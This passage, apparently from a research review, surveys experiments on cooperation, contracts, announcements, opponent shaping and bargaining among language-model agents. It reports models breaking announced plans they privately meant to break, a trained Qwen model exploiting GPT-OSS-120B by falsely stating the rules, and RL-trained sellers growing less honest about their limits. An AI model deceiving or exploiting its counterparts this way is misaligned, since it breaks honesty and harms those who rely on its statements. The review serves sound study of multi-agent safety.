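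A contract can instead change the payoffs so that cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Suppose a player that defects against a cooperator must transfer 1.5 to the cooperator. The defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. The cooperator's payoff rises from 0 to 1.5, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection.

Tewolde and colleagues had the models write the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then vote on them, and one good proposal was often enough. GPT-4o wrote some of the poorest plans and often failed to delegate to a mediator with a good plan, which helps explain why mediation scored lower than contracts before users switched models. The experimenters' voting rule always selected a single proposal, breaking ties at random, so the models never had to resolve a dispute over terms themselves. Rival developers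 would first need to agree on such a rule.

The average score also does not show how the gains were divided. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. In these games, a player can score higher than it would under mutual cooperation only by lowering another player's score, so contracts still allowed exploitation.

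All the arrangements except the single round can support full cooperation in equilibrium, given enough information and a high enough chance of further rounds, but universal defection is also an equilibrium in each. The scores therefore measure how well these particular models cooperated when cooperation was possible. The high scores after users switched models are encouraging, but the simulation included only six general-purpose models, none built to exploit the others.

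Cobben and colleagues tested weaker versions of these arrangements on six models by adding a few sentences to their stories. A recommendation from a respected mediator raised the success rate by 31 percentage points. The mediator had no power to act, so this gain may partly reflect a readiness to follow expert advice. A statement that the other side had signed a binding contract raised success by only 3 points. It did harm in Chicken, where each driver learned that the other had committed to swerve, so both often went straight. Crashes rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with the contract and to 26 percent with non-binding messages.

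### Models that read announcements differently

Agents can tell each other what they plan to do even without a mediator or an enforceable contract. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such announcements are with GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each of ten rounds, five agents privately wrote down a plan, announced an action to the group and then acted, and they were free to do something other than what they had announced.

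No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In groups of identical models, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in one game and 15.3 percent in another. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent. In the games with the most broken promises, the models had usually stated in their private plans that they intended to break them.

A group can evidently still cooperate when all its members break their announcements in the same way. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. Five Llama agents usually announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. Their average payoff was 2.99, just below the 3 they would get if everyone always ordered cheap meals. Five GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements almost as often, but they ordered expensive meals and got 2.

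Mixed groups had no such shared habit. Shi and colleagues report that some models treated announcements as commitments while others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth, although every agent saw all announcements, actions and payoffs after each round. This resembles the mismatched conventions of agents from separate training runs, except that nobody had trained these models to play the games.

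### Standard reinforcement learning makes models greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues examined the effect of further training. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each game's return with the average from similar games. Each model played against itself, with both sides sharing the same weights, and training credited each side only with its own reward.

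Every model family became greedy in all three games tested. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where neutral labels replaced "cooperate" and "defect", all the models began with rewards above the greedy level and fell to it gradually. Their initial habits gave them a better starting point than a random policy, but the same training pressure removed this advantage.

The most demanding game was Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then each claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, each player gets coins in proportion to its claim.

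The best joint policy is to report hands honestly and give all ten coins to the player that values them more. That player gets 100 and the other gets 0, so over many rounds each averages 50. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Models trained with standard reinforcement learning also averaged 27.5, because they usually reported their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins.

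Training each agent on the sum of both rewards raised the score of Qwen-2.5-7B, a 2024 model, to 49.9 when it played against itself. But these cooperative agents scored only 17.5 against greedy agents, which scored 50.6, so they would be a poor choice to deploy among rivals.

A model can be this vulnerable without special training. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model from 2025, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, and the gap in their rewards then widened. It did this partly by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, for example, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B would accept this. A single run against GPT-5 Nano had a similar result. Both exploited models used little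 reasoning, and a model that reasoned for longer might have noticed the false claim. But a frozen model, like the fixed strategies in earlier sections, gives its opponent unlimited chances to search for a weakness.

### Training for reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that makes an agent more likely to help a partner when the interaction has gone well for the agent. They also had each agent play some of its games against earlier versions of itself. Agents became greedy in every run without the shaping term. When agents didn't play against their earlier versions, they earned 82.7 in a simpler splitting game, about the same as greedy play, instead of 111.4.

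The table gives average rewards in Trust-and-Split for Qwen-2.5-7B, over eight training runs.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent with itself | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with itself | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

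Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners, though they took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. In a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze these agents and trained new ones against them with standard reinforcement learning. The new agents learned to cooperate because cooperation earned them more than greed did. The same kind of training had taught an agent to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, so the partner's policy made the difference.

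The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Training still requires the partner's rewards, although the finished agent can play without them.

The score of 41.6 comes from agents playing themselves, and Piche and colleagues did not pair agents from different runs. If two of eight runs produce greedy agents, 13 of the 28 possible pairs of runs include at least one greedy agent. Agents in the other 15 pairs might cooperate, but they could also fail if they have learned incompatible ways of signalling or punishing.

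### Shaping another language model

A language model can also exploit a partner that is still learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which adapts the idea behind M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. ShapeLLM stores the shaper's memory in the prompt, which contains the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome across episodes.

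All the agents were copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model from 2024, and each pair trained together. A naive learner updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five such episodes, to raise its total reward over all of them.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
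| Repeated Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Repeated stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper at first cooperated often enough to keep the other player cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating itself. The other player earned far less than the payoff of 1 it could have secured by always defecting. In Chicken, two naive learners always settled on one of the two equilibria, and which one yielded was random. A shaper made the other player yield every time. In the stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by exploiting the other, the shaper led both players to the better equilibrium, which naive pairs reached in 10 percent of runs.

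A shaper's effect on its partner therefore depended on the game's payoffs. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it preferred mutual cooperation, both agents cooperated. A summary of the current episode's moves so far was not enough to turn an ordinary learner into a shaper.

These experiments used a single small model that could output only one token per move, so the players could not argue, make promises or complain. They also paired shapers only with naive learners. In earlier experiments with small networks, shapers trained against naive learners crashed into each other in Chicken. Whether two language-model shapers would do the same is unknown.

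### How often language models fail to agree

GT-HarmBench includes 141 stories with the structure of the concert game, in which both sides want to make the same choice but disagree about which. Two players choosing at random would match half the time. The fifteen models, each playing itself without communication, matched 47 percent of the time overall, ranging from 23 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 68 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

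Pairing answers from different models, rather than from two copies of the same model, raised the average match rate by about 6 percentage points, and by 22 points for GPT-5.2. This reverses the usual gap between self-play and cross-play, in which agents coordinate better with their training partners because they have had time to settle on a convention. Two copies of a language model that never trained on the game have had no such chance. If the model tends to choose whatever its own side prefers, two copies on opposite sides will choose different things. Cobben and colleagues calculated the cross-model figures by matching up single answers afterwards, so the figures measure how often models initially disagree, not whether they would keep disagreeing.

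Models that can talk and make repeated offers seem to do much better. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), buyers and sellers bargained over groceries for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's maximum price was always above the seller's minimum, so a deal that suited both was always possible.

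Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B reached a deal in 97.5 to 100 percent of bargains, depending on the model and on who knew the other's limit, which implies that about 11 of 1,600 bargains failed. Private information caused few failures, but it affected the price. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, the buyer got 58 to 70 percent of the gains, although theory for similar games predicts that the informed side will do better. Uninformed agents opened about two thirds of the time with demands that the other side could not accept, and informed agents made concessions, so being uninformed worked like a commitment to a tough position.

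These deal rates are weak evidence that deadlock is rare between rival developers' models. Each model bargained only with itself, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues left pairings of different models to future work. Price is also easy to compromise on, because each side can move by a few cents, whereas the concert game offers only two choices, with no compromise between them. CoopEval and the experiments on announcements mixed models from different developers, but neither measured how often the models failed to reach a bargain. All the models that played are also older than the leading models of late 2026. Claude Fable 5, for instance, only judged transcripts in the bargaining study.

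Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, to maximise its own gains from bargaining. When they trained one set of weights to play both roles, it closed fewer deals with itself than the model did before this training, and the total gains fell by up to 14 percent of what was available. Sellers also became less honest about their limits, although the reward had no term for honesty.

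Sellers trained against a frozen, untrained buyer pushed prices up sharply. With one training method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. These sellers depended on the buyer giving way. In one condition, they closed 63 percent of deals when both sides could exchange messages. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages, leaving only offers, the sellers kept demanding high prices and closed 2.5 percent.
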